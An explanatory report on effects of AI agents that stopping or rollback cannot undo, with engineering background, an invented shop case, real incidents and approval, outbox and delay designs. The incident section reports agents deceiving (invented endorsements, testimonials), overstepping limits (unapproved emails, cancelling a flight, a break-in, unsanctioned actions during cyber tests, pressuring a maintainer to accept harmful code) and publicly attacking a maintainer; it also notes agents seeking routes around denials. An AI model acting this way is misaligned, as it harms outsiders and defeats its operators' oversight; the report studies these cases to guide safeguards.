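# Effects of AI agents on outside people and systems that cannot be recalled

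## Effects that stopping an agent does not undo

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, using tools such as an email account, a web browser or a company's ordering system. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, counted a system as an agent only if it met four criteria. It had to work with little human oversight, pursue a broad goal by splitting it into steps, handle loosely worded tasks of different kinds, and change things outside the conversation, which in practice meant having write access to a computer and a choice of tools. Write access is the property that matters to people outside the conversation. A chatbot that gets a price wrong misleads the person who asked, but an agent can also send the wrong price to a whole mailing list or place an order based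 on it.

The *operator* of an agent is the person or organisation that runs it and gives it its accounts and tasks. The *developer* is the company that makes the model or the agent product. An *outsider* is anyone the agent affects who neither runs nor controls it. Outsiders who have a contract or a transaction with the operator, such as a shop or a supplier, are *counterparties*, and those who have neither are *strangers*. An *outward action* is one that affects a system or a mind the operator does not control, such as sending an email, publishing a post, buying something or filing a form. An effect is *unrecallable* if the operator cannot remove it on its own. Unrecallable effects are not necessarily permanent. For example, a supplier may well agree to cancel an order, but the operator needs that agreement.

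### What a stop does

When an agent sends an email, its model produces a request and a conventional program that holds the email account sends the message, as Perez (2026) describes in *The Law of Stop*, a law article on how to halt AI systems. People who want to stop an agent therefore act on the program by revoking its credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let it use an account), closing the account or cutting the connection. Any requests the model produces after that have no effect.

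Not every operator has a control for pausing or stopping an agent. Staufer and colleagues found documented pause or stop functions for 20 of 30 agents, and none for four agents that run autonomously. On some business platforms, operators can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. Stops also seem to be uncommon when things go wrong. Perez had two language models code 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and they recorded no stop in about 80 per cent of them. Stopping an agent at one point can also leave activity running at another. For example, a message that the agent has already placed in a mail provider's queue may still be sent later.

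When a stop works, its effect on each action depends on how far the action has got. A request the program has not yet sent will not be sent, but one already on its way may still go through. Of the 30 indexed agents, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. The protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) covers requests in progress. The agent's side can notify a server that it wants to cancel a request, and the server should then stop work and free the resources. But the server may ignore the notice if it has finished processing or if the request cannot be cancelled. The notice can also arrive after the server has done the work and sent its answer. The agent's side should ignore an answer that arrives after it cancels, so the operator may not know whether the request went through.

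Stopping an agent does not undo actions that have already reached other people or systems. The EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar, but Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state. The simplest case in the article is the red button beside an escalator, which works because the danger comes mostly from the motion. Halting an agent, however, does not prevent forty people from reading the emails it has already sent them.

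### What rollback restores

Many agent products also offer *rollback*, which restores a system to an earlier recorded state. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents*, a documentation page for its Agent Development Kit, describes a function that returns a session to the point before a chosen request. The function restores the session's own data and removes the later exchanges from the model's input. It does not manage outside systems, and Google says developers are responsible for restoring those. Anthropic documents tighter limits for the file rewind in its kit for building agents, the Claude Agent SDK. That function reverses edits that certain tools made to local files, but it does not track files on a network or changes made through shell commands.

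Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, explain the pattern by splitting an agent's state into two layers. The first is the agent's context, the text it works from, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point. The second is the state of the world, which the agent's actions have changed and a program can only partly restore. They argue that the limit comes from the actions, not the quality of the software, because even a better planner or a more capable model cannot unsend a delivered email or reverse a settled payment.

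Designers of agent systems mostly accept this limit. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed security design, takes a snapshot before any destructive change, but notes that snapshots may not help with calls to third-party services, sent emails and published messages. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, describes rollback as the rarest capability in the field and says that undoing an outside effect, such as a payment, is even rarer. Repair is difficult partly because an operator needs to know which actions the agent took because of bad data, and most of the surveyed systems do not record that link when the agent acts.

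Rolling back only the agent can add to the damage outside. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that transfers $500, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the transfer. Nothing in the restored state shows that the payment happened, so the agent pays again. A bank would normally catch the repeat by its reference number, but the model writes a new request with a new number, so the bank processes it as a new payment. In their test against simulated services, all ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate action, and none of the ten runs without one did. The test was small, with one model and one agent program. They also gathered user reports and documentation from 12 agent frameworks and found problems with the outside effects of tool calls in all of them. Many of these problems were actions that ran twice.

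### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out when an actor can put things back exactly as they were. All of the following must hold:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history that the actor can reach or in a copy made before the action.
2. The actor can already write that state back, without another person's intervention.
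3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may supply the record. It gives nobody the power to write the old state back, and it does nothing about people who have already seen the new one. For six common outward actions, in their ordinary form, the conditions work out as follows. (An API call is a request that one program sends to another.)

| Outward action | Full record of the earlier state? | Can the operator write it back alone? | Still unseen and unused by outsiders? |
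|---|---|---|---|
| Sent email | Yes: there was no message | No: the message sits in the recipient's mailbox | No, from delivery |
| Public post | Yes: there was no post | Usually: the operator can delete its own post | No, from the first reader |
| Purchase | Yes, on the operator's side | No: the order sits in the seller's system | No, from the moment the seller receives it |
| Submitted form | Yes, if the operator kept any earlier filing | No: the receiving body controls its own register | No, from receipt |
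| API call that starts another firm's process | Often not: only the other firm knows what its systems held before | No | No, from the moment the other firm's system receives the call |
| Wrong record passed to a partner | Only if someone kept the value that the record replaced | Not unless the partner gave the operator write access | No, from receipt |

An operator can delete an agent's public post, but people who read it will still know what it said. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if someone can delete the stored message. They are less strict about side effects. If an agent changes a shared calendar and the software automatically notifies colleagues, they rate the action by whether the agent can restore the calendar. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counted every notification as a disclosure might rate such actions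 as harder to reverse.

Their scheme has five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover, and irreversible. *Compensation* here means a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it, such as a refund or a cancelled booking. They applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol. Of these, 333 only read information. In the draft labels, 115 of the 203 tools that change something are classed as irreversible and 31 as restorable. The labels are uncertain judgements about tools, not counts of what agents do. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools with AI suggestions in view, 75 ratings matched the draft, 67 classed the tool's effects as harder to undo, and six as easier.

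Schemes that classify actions by whether they can be undone disagree about sent email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, since the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi call it irreversible, since a correction does not make anyone who read the first message forget it. The disagreement is mainly about what a remedy should achieve, because an operator can sometimes get an acceptable result even when the earlier state cannot be restored.

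Restoring an earlier state is not always desirable, because it can erase work that others have done since. In one set of tests, Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had a second writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A procedure that removed only the agent's edit kept the later work, but when both edits fell on the same line, it changed nothing and left the conflict unresolved. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but also deleted a row that someone had since added to the table. These tests used local files and databases that the experimenters had full write access to. An outside partner who builds on a wrong record is in the second writer's position, and the operator cannot even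 open the partner's file.

### Real actions and the output commit problem

Decades before language models, database engineers distinguished actions that can be undone from actions that cannot. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a transaction as a group of changes that either all take effect (the transaction commits) or all vanish (it aborts). It sorts the actions inside a transaction into three kinds by what an abort requires. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, do not need to be undone. The system can and must undo protected actions, such as ordinary database updates. The third kind is *real actions*, of which Gray wrote, "once done, the action cannot be undone". His examples were cash dispensers and airplane wings.

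Gray's rule was that a system must defer real actions until the transaction commits. This protects against a transaction that fails halfway, but not against one that completes and turns out to be a mistake. His only remedy for a mistaken transaction was to run further transactions. He gave the example of a human travel agent who books flights, cars and hotel rooms for a customer who then cancels the trip. Each booking is a finished transaction with another company, so the travel agent cannot abort it unilaterally and has to run a new transaction to cancel it.

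The same paper explains the reason for the condition about outsiders. If a second transaction has read the output of a first, undoing the first also requires undoing the second, which is impossible if the second has already committed. Databases prevent this by hiding a transaction's changes from everyone else until it commits. An outward action cannot be hidden this way because its purpose is to reach someone else. In an interview a quarter of a century later, The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006), Gray said more loosely that things are reversible while they stay inside the system, but once they leak out, as when a machine drills a hole in metal, the compensation has to happen outside the computer's world.

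Engineers of distributed systems, in which many programs cooperate by exchanging messages, call a related difficulty the *output commit problem*. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, describes programs that save checkpoints and return to them after a crash. If a sender returns to a point before it sent a message, the receiver must also return to a point before the message arrived. Otherwise, the receiver's state would include a message that was never sent. This works as long as every party can roll back, but a printer cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine cannot recover money it has paid out. Before sending output to such a device, the system must therefore make sure that it can recover the state from which it sends the output, whatever fails later.

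The classical solution keeps a machine's records consistent with what it has already released. It does not recover the cash or check whether the payout was right. That was enough for the failures the survey covers, in which a program stops working and loses its memory, but an agent's output may itself be wrong.

### An invented example: stopped at 09:06

In this invented case, a furniture shop uses a purchasing agent to restock a desk that sells for €490, tell 400 customers it is back in stock, and keep the related paperwork up to date. The shop starts the agent at 09:00, and the agent misreads a spreadsheet.

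At 09:01 the agent orders 200 desks from the supplier instead of the 20 the shop wanted. At 09:02 it starts emailing customers a price of €49, and at 09:03 it posts a notice with the same price on the shop's public page. At 09:04 it files an import declaration for 200 desks with the customs authority. At 09:05 it sends a record to a supplier-rating service, with which the shop exchanges data, stating that a joinery firm named Lind failed to deliver. Lind has never dealt with the shop. The firm that was late has a similar name. At 09:06 the owner notices the price and revokes the agent's credentials, but 40 emails have already gone out.

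The stop does its job, and 360 customers never receive the wrong price. At 09:07 the following things exist:

| What exists | Who holds it | What the shop can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| An order for 200 desks | The supplier | Ask the supplier to cancel or reduce it |
| 40 emails offering a desk at €49 | 40 customers, and anyone to whom they forward the message | Delete its own copies; write again |
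| A public notice with the same price | The platform, and any reader who remembers or copied it | Delete the notice |
| An import declaration for 200 desks | The customs authority | Ask to amend or withdraw it, under the authority's rules |
| A record that Lind failed to deliver | The rating service, and any subscriber who has already fetched it | Send a corrected record |

The shop can remove only the notice, and people who have already seen it will still remember it. The shop already deals with the supplier, the customers and the rating service, so it at least knows whom to write to. Lind has no dealings with the shop and does not know that the record exists. The shop does not know either until somebody reads through what the agent did.

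Suppose the shop now restores its own systems to their 09:00 state. Its order book and outbox no longer show the order or the emails, but the supplier still has an order for 200 desks. The restored records are less accurate than the ones they replaced. Elnozahy and colleagues describe this mismatch, in which others have received messages that the sender's restored records don't show as sent. If the shop restarts the agent from there, the agent may order the desks a second time. The shop should keep the log of those six minutes out of the rollback.

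At 09:07, much of the harm may not have happened yet. Perhaps the supplier has not packed any desks, most of the emails are unread, and no subscriber has looked up Lind. The shop cannot tell from its own systems, and any of this could change within the hour.

### Four views of what to do

*Parallax* proposes requiring a person's approval before an agent takes an irreversible action on an outside system. Others, including Zhai and colleagues, would build cancellation and compensation into the outside services themselves, because no improvement to the agent can substitute for this. A third view is that the operator should have a duty of *retraction* (withdrawing or correcting what has already reached others) and of *notification* (telling the people affected, or an authority, what the agent did). The remaining view is to hold the operator responsible through contracts and payment rules that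 give outsiders *recourse*, a right to money, cancellation or another remedy.

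## What agents have done to outsiders and what their operators did next

Between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, AI agents sent charities false endorsements, attacked a volunteer programmer by name and gave away a large holding of cryptocurrency. In several cases the operator, the outsider or both published an account of what happened afterwards. Most of the operators' responses concerned what the agent would do next time, and fewer dealt with what it had already sent out.

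### AI Village's emails to charities and programmers

AI Village is a public experiment in which language models, each with its own computer and email account, work for hours a day on goals set by the operator, a non-profit called Sage. One goal was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. An agent built an online tool for checking whether someone qualifies for benefits, and four agents running on Anthropic's Claude models began promoting it to charities. For a later goal, they made a daily puzzle game and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. In two weeks the four agents tried to send about 300 emails, according to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (2025), and most of them contained errors or made-up claims. By luck, only a few dozen emails reached anyone, because the agents had also made up most of the addresses.

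Two representatives of one charity, Heifer International, replied separately, and both declined. One agent took the refusal as a sign that Heifer had reviewed the tool, and it presented this to the other agents as "social proof". The claim grew over dozens of emails until one agent wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it around the world. Another email credited Heifer with speed tests that a different agent had run. The emails about the game contained invented user numbers and testimonials from teachers who did not exist.

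Heifer's position resembles that of Lind, the joinery firm in the invented case, because the agents made false statements about Heifer to other organisations. Heifer at least knew that the agents existed, but to learn what they were telling others, its staff would have had to search the experiment's public logs or wait for another charity to ask. Sage's post of 21 November 2025 analyses the errors frankly and at length but mentions no correction to the charities or the journalists. The agents kept their email accounts.

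On Christmas Day the goal was to do random acts of kindness, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 wrote to thank famous programmers, including Anders Hejlsberg at 10:14, Guido van Rossum at 10:28 and Rob Pike at 10:43. Pike co-created the programming language Go and the text encoding standard UTF-8. Simon Willison (2025) reconstructed the sequence from the experiment's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. The agent needed several short sessions to finish the email to Pike. About six minutes passed between the log entry that first gives his address and the one that records the email as sent, and no person reviewed the draft in that time.

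Pike responded with a furious public post. He objected to a machine thanking him at all, rather than to any inaccuracy in the email, so a correction would not have addressed his complaint, and he had already read the email by the time he could object.

Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, replied that the team had now told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, both in their standing instructions and in direct messages. He thought the team should probably have done this more than a month earlier, before the November post, when the agents began emailing organisations about poverty. He also expected that the emails had wasted little of anybody's time. Willison disagreed with the whole approach. He thought the November post focused on the wrong problem, because agents will obviously make mistakes and the fault lay in letting them write to strangers without human review. He first thought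 Sage should simply have taken the email accounts away, but he came to accept the instruction as a remedy because an agent with free use of a computer could open another account, so it would need to be told not to send such emails anyway.

The emails were signed with the model's name, and Willison saw people angry at Anthropic, the model's developer, for emailing strangers. Anthropic had no part in running the experiment, and the email to Pike named AI Village and its website.

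### The post about a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an account named MJ Rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, a program that lets people set up their own agents. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in any new contribution, and Shambaugh had written up this task as practice for beginners. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words on its website, accusing Shambaugh by name of prejudice and gatekeeping, and linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code.

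Shambaugh described the incident in a series of posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He charted the account's activity using a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had worked out, and found one continuous stretch of 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent published the attack 8 hours into that stretch. It published an apology during the same stretch, then kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about it. The original text of the attack stayed online after the apology.

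About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw around the internet took the agent's side, generally where somebody had linked directly to the agent's blog rather than to his own account or the full discussion. This is his impression of comments about himself, and he did not survey them systematically. The pattern is plausible, though, because the apology and the rebuttal were on different pages from the attack.

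The operator did not answer for days, then came forward anonymously and told Shambaugh they had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had given it its own accounts on an isolated machine and switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything it did. By their account, they neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, they replied only "you should act more professional". The Decoder quoted their conditional apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." They had let the agent run for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

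No outsider can verify this account. Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human had been posing as an agent all along. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might behave this way on its own, but noted that an operator could easily prompt it to. Which of these happened affects how much the operator is to blame, but makes little difference to what Shambaugh had to do.

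He spent hours on the day of the attack writing his own account, hoping people would read it before they accepted the agent's version. He publicly asked the operator to contact him and offered them anonymity. He also talked to reporters, and analysed the activity data and published it. He thought himself unusually well prepared, because he already knew how such agents worked, had removed his personal details from data brokers' lists and had frozen his credit reports. When the operator came forward, he asked them to shut the agent down, and by the time he wrote about it the agent's account was no longer active on GitHub. He asked GitHub not to delete the account, so that a public record would remain. Outsiders in his position may want an agent shut down but its traces kept as evidence of what it did.

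### Ars Technica's retraction

That Friday, the technology news site Ars Technica ran an article about the attack without interviewing Shambaugh. It attributed to his blog several sentences he had never written, including one warning that inaccurate material published by agents can become part of a lasting public record.

Benj Edwards, one of the article's two writers, took responsibility. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, he said he had been ill and in a hurry, and had mistakenly used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog instead of the real text. A journalist used a chatbot and his publication printed the result, so no agent acted on its own here. But the agent's post had prompted the article, and within three days Shambaugh had to deal with a second set of false statements, from a party unconnected to the first.

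Ars Technica took the article down the same day. Its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, then published a note in which he admitted the fabrication, apologised to readers and to Shambaugh, and reported that a review of recent work had found no other cases. But in the notice that replaced the article, preserved in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, the only reason Ars Technica gave was that the story "did not meet our standards". Shambaugh found that some readers took this to mean that the attack itself had not happened as described. He asked Ars Technica to restore the full article and state exactly why it had retracted it.

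His request goes against the usual instinct to delete. The article's account of the attack was largely accurate, and taking the page down removed that account along with the quotations. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring an old copy likewise also erased a second writer's good work. The deletion didn't remove every copy of the article either, and Shambaugh could still link to an archived one.

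Shambaugh still saw the retraction as an example of accountability working. The publisher had a name and a reputation to protect, and the more than 1,300 people who commented on its statement knew whom to criticise. He had no such person or organisation to pressure over the agent's post.

### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether the most capable models could help with cyberattacks, among other things. In July 2026 it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated computer networks it uses for these tests. The models had access to the open internet, and the developers' misuse filters were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet across 10 of the runs, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an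 agent tried to get harmful code into an open-source project and pressed a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the agents' actions had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general monitoring of the institute's network, because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran.

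The agents left accounts, messages and other material on GitHub, and later agents in the same tests found and reused some of it. AISI had to turn to GitHub, which helped it remove the material and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties. When it published its account, it planned to have METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently, but the two had not yet agreed on the scope. For future tests, AISI promised to limit internet access more tightly and to use monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

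AISI found no real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. The technical report qualifies this finding with "to the best of our knowledge" in a passage that Willison quotes. Much of the credit belongs to strangers, including the maintainer and a member of the public who suspected that a piece of code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through people's vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup.

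This is the most thorough clean-up of any case here, and AISI had advantages that most operators lack. It had records of every run, as well as a security team and specialists who could read them. As a public body, it also had reasons to publish. The person behind MJ Rathbun, by contrast, followed a hobby project through short messages and its blog.

### What Hugging Face had to do after a break-in

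Earlier the same month, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and compromised parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July. According to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It had not yet publicly identified whose agents they were. OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity on 19 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected credentials, tightened controls on its computing clusters, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered a record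 of about 17,600 agent actions and found no unauthorised changes in the software it had shipped.

### An unapproved email, unwanted bookings and a mistaken payment

Personal assistants act through their users' accounts, so other people see the user's name on whatever the agent does. Instinct, an invitation-only assistant made by Spear Street Technology, can connect to a person's email, calendar and messages and run errands such as booking flights. In August 2026, Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that it had sent an email from her account without checking with her. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* describes the email as innocuous. Stanton lost trust in the product and disconnected her email. Spear Street later said it had made changes to prevent some actions.

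Stanton is the operator in this case and Spear Street is the developer. The outsider is whoever received the email, which came from Stanton's real address without her approval. The database has no report of whether the recipient learned of this or what they did. This is the only unapproved email with a named witness. However, *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, refers to emails in the plural.

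The database lists a second report from the same month, in which another user disconnected Instinct from Google and it then summarised emails it had kept. Disconnecting an account blocks new access but does not delete copies already made. Most messages in an inbox come from other people, who also have an interest in those copies but usually don't know which assistant has read them.

Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) collects three complaints about the AI assistant Instinct, mostly from users' own posts. One user asked Instinct about the cancellation terms of a flight, and it cancelled the flight. A man in Los Angeles paid a $200 cancellation fee for a restaurant table he had not authorised. Resy, a restaurant booking service, temporarily suspended another user's account after the assistant flooded the platform with reservation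 attempts. The restaurant could charge a fee and Resy could suspend an account without knowing that an agent was involved, and both measures fell on the users.

A larger payment went wrong in February 2026. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with about $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and the goal of trading it up to $1 million. According to HODL FM, he announced on X that he had told the agent to "make no mistakes." On 22 February another X user asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $300, for a medical expense. The agent sent him about 52 million LOBSTAR tokens, its entire holding of a speculative cryptocurrency named after it.

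According to DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens*, Pash said the transfer happened because a session reset had wiped the agent's memory of its own state. The duplicate payments in Zheng and colleagues' tests had a related cause, because the agent's records there also did not match money that existed elsewhere.

Reports of the loss range from about $250,000 to about $450,000, mainly because the token's price kept moving. The recipient sold the tokens for only about $40,000 because there were too few buyers to take so many at the listed price, as Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* explains. Nobody can reverse such a transfer on the blockchain, so Pash could recover the money only if the recipient chose to send it back. Pash published a retrospective the next day. The recipient, who was the outsider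 in this case, had nothing to repair and came away richer. There is some doubt about whether the transfer was an accident, because the token rose 32 per cent afterwards and *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* notes speculation on X that it was a publicity stunt.

### Why these cases do not give a rate

Someone had to notice each of these events and have a reason to publish it. Pike and Stanton are well known in their industries, Shambaugh had a blog and the skill to investigate, and AISI and Sage run experiments to find out what agents do. The Lobstar Wilde payment spread partly because people found it funny. A small firm that loses a customer over a false record like the one about Lind may never discover the cause, so no database would include the case. Harmless errors and the many outward actions that went as the operator intended are also missing. This selection could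 therefore make agents look more or less dangerous than they are.

A tally of incidents depends heavily on how they are counted and classified. The AI Incident Database lists the matplotlib post and the Ars Technica retraction as two incidents, though one led to the other. Most of AISI's 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. The database treats Stanton's email as an incident, while the OECD's monitor classes the Instinct reports as a hazard because nobody has documented any actual harm.

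AISI's figures include the runs in which nothing went wrong, and unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8 per cent of the runs. The rate differed greatly between models. Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies that the first model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs and the second in one of 35. Neither rate applies to a purchasing agent in a shop, because the models were attempting cyberattacks with their filters off, and in some runs a faulty task description led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

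Anthropic ran a much larger search after Claude reached the open internet in four incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is useful evidence that incidents of that severity were rare in the material searched. It does not show how often agents do less serious things, such as sending a charity a false endorsement. Measuring that would require records of ordinary use and a way to check what reached outsiders, and outsiders seldom have either.

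## The case for holding outward actions before they are released

When an effect can't be recalled, the operator has the most control over it just before release. While an email is still a draft or an order is still an unsubmitted form, the operator can correct it with a few keystrokes. A minute after release, the same correction may need the agreement of a supplier or a customs office. People who favour holding outward actions conclude that operators should put their main check before release, even if it is imperfect, because most later remedies depend on somebody else.

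Supporters of holding outward actions also object to making outsiders do the checking, because a supplier's staff spend time on a mistaken order even when they agree to fix it. In May 2026 Willison wrote about an experiment in which an agent made ordering mistakes and often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. It had also sent diagrams to the police, who returned them for revision. He thought this was much worse than the unwanted email to Rob Pike, and he wanted such experiments to keep their own people in the loop for outward actions that affect others.

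In his post about Pike, Willison had gone further and argued that humans should decide whether to contact a stranger and take up their time. More accurate models would not resolve this objection, because an agent can still send an accurate email that no person decided to send.

Some designs prevent the agent from sending anything. *Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on Martin Fowler's website, describes an agent that can read its owner's email but has no internet connection. It writes draft replies in a plain text file for the owner to review. The main risk the essay discusses is theft, since a stranger could email the agent instructions to forward a password-reset message. An agent that cannot send email cannot follow such instructions or write to strangers uninvited. The essay acknowledges that this agent is far less capable than one with full access.

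OpenAI tried something less strict with Operator, its agent for using websites. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes the part on confirmations from the agent's standing instructions, which Johann Rehberger obtained. Operator was to ask the user before the final step of any task with external side effects, such as a purchase or a message, but not before intermediate steps such as putting an item in a cart. Such an instruction works only if the model follows it. Whoever runs an agent can instead put the hold in the conventional program that carries out the model's requests, and there are three common ways to do this.

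### Approval of each action

An approval gate works as follows:

1. The model produces a request, such as an email to a named customer.
2. The program that controls the email account holds the request and shows it to a person.
3. The person approves, rejects or edits it.
4. The program sends the approved version, or reports the refusal to the model.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain-language summary of the action, the agent's reason for taking it, and a clear rule for what happens if nobody answers. That rule should be to pause, because releasing the action after a timeout protects only operators who happen to be watching.

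According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show the person only a raw command on a single line, and some ask whether to allow "this action" with no context.

Even a full description of the action may not be enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed may lie somewhere else. For example, a message that summarises a technical fault looks harmless unless the reader knows that the agent copied part of it from a file of passwords.

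A refusal can also fail to prevent the outcome. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a denial. This helps when the person objected only to the method, but if they objected to the purpose, the agent may still achieve it by other means. An operator who refuses an email to a customer should therefore make sure the refusal also covers a text message to that customer.

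### An outbox for the whole run

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, try to solve the problem of missing context by checking a whole task at once. Their program sits between the model and its tools and works in three stages:

1. **Prepare.** The agent works as usual, but the program makes changes to local files in a separate copy and puts outward actions in an outbox without sending them. Each outbox entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results that the content draws on, and whether the agent has authority to send it.
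2. **Validate.** The program checks the files and the outbox together against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the operator's policies.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, the program makes the file changes real and releases the outbox. If it fails, the program discards both. If an action needs a person's approval, the program holds it until the person decides, and the approval covers only that action, that destination and a limited time.

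Cordon combines Gray's rule of deferring real actions with a check of the completed work before release. In its main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is routine, and the leak becomes visible only when the program traces the message back to the logs.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that each led the agent towards a policy violation. Without protection, the agent committed the violation in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as rules for individual tools and filters on outgoing text, stopped 14 violations in time, detected five only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before release. The result shows that checking the whole run can catch violations that narrower checks miss. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary work, because Chen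 and colleagues built the tasks around the boundaries of existing defences. Only two of the five kinds of violation involved sending secrets out, and the others were sensitive file changes and mass deletions.

The delay in these tests was moderate. When the reviewer approved everything, the average task took 5.8 seconds longer, an increase of 22.7 per cent. A reviewer who was not immediately available would add far more. On two sets of ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

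Separate evidence suggests that a check of the whole run would find signs of error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred about 18 per cent of the way through. In 72 per cent of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues conclude that an independent judge reading this unused evidence could detect many of the errors. They studied only failed runs, mostly on question-answering tasks, so their figures don't show how many errors such a judge would catch in a shop's daily business, or how many false alarms it would raise.

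An outbox has two other limits. Cordon can hold only actions that pass through it, so a plug-in that acts by another route bypasses the check. An agent also cannot postpone an action if it needs the answer to continue. For example, a purchasing agent that needs to know what a supplier has in stock before it decides what to order must send that question before the run is complete. The operator must then release actions in stages, and each check covers only the work so far. An outbox therefore suits a mailing or a day's orders better than a negotiation.

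### A timed delay

Many email programs have an undo-send function, which holds each message for a set period before sending it. If the user cancels in that time, the message goes back to the drafts. Nothing has to be recalled, because the message has not yet left. An operator can apply the same delay to everything an agent sends, orders or files.

If nobody responds, an approval gate that pauses on a timeout keeps holding the action, while a delay eventually releases it. A delay therefore takes up nobody's attention, but it works only if someone notices the mistake in time. In the invented furniture shop, the owner saw the wrong price five minutes after the agent's first outward action. A ten-minute delay would have kept everything the agent sent from leaving the shop, provided the owner both revoked the agent's credentials and emptied the queue.

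In the AI Security Institute's tests, three days passed between the agents' first unsanctioned actions and the alert, so holding actions for ten minutes would have made no difference. An operator should therefore base the delay on how long it usually takes to notice a problem. Someone who checks the agent's work once a day needs a delay of about a day, which is too long for many orders and most correspondence.

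### When a hold is worth its cost

A simple rule for choosing which actions to hold compares the expected loss with the cost of the check. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the loss that would remain after the best available repair, and *c* the cost of checking, including the cost of the wait. The operator should hold the action when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

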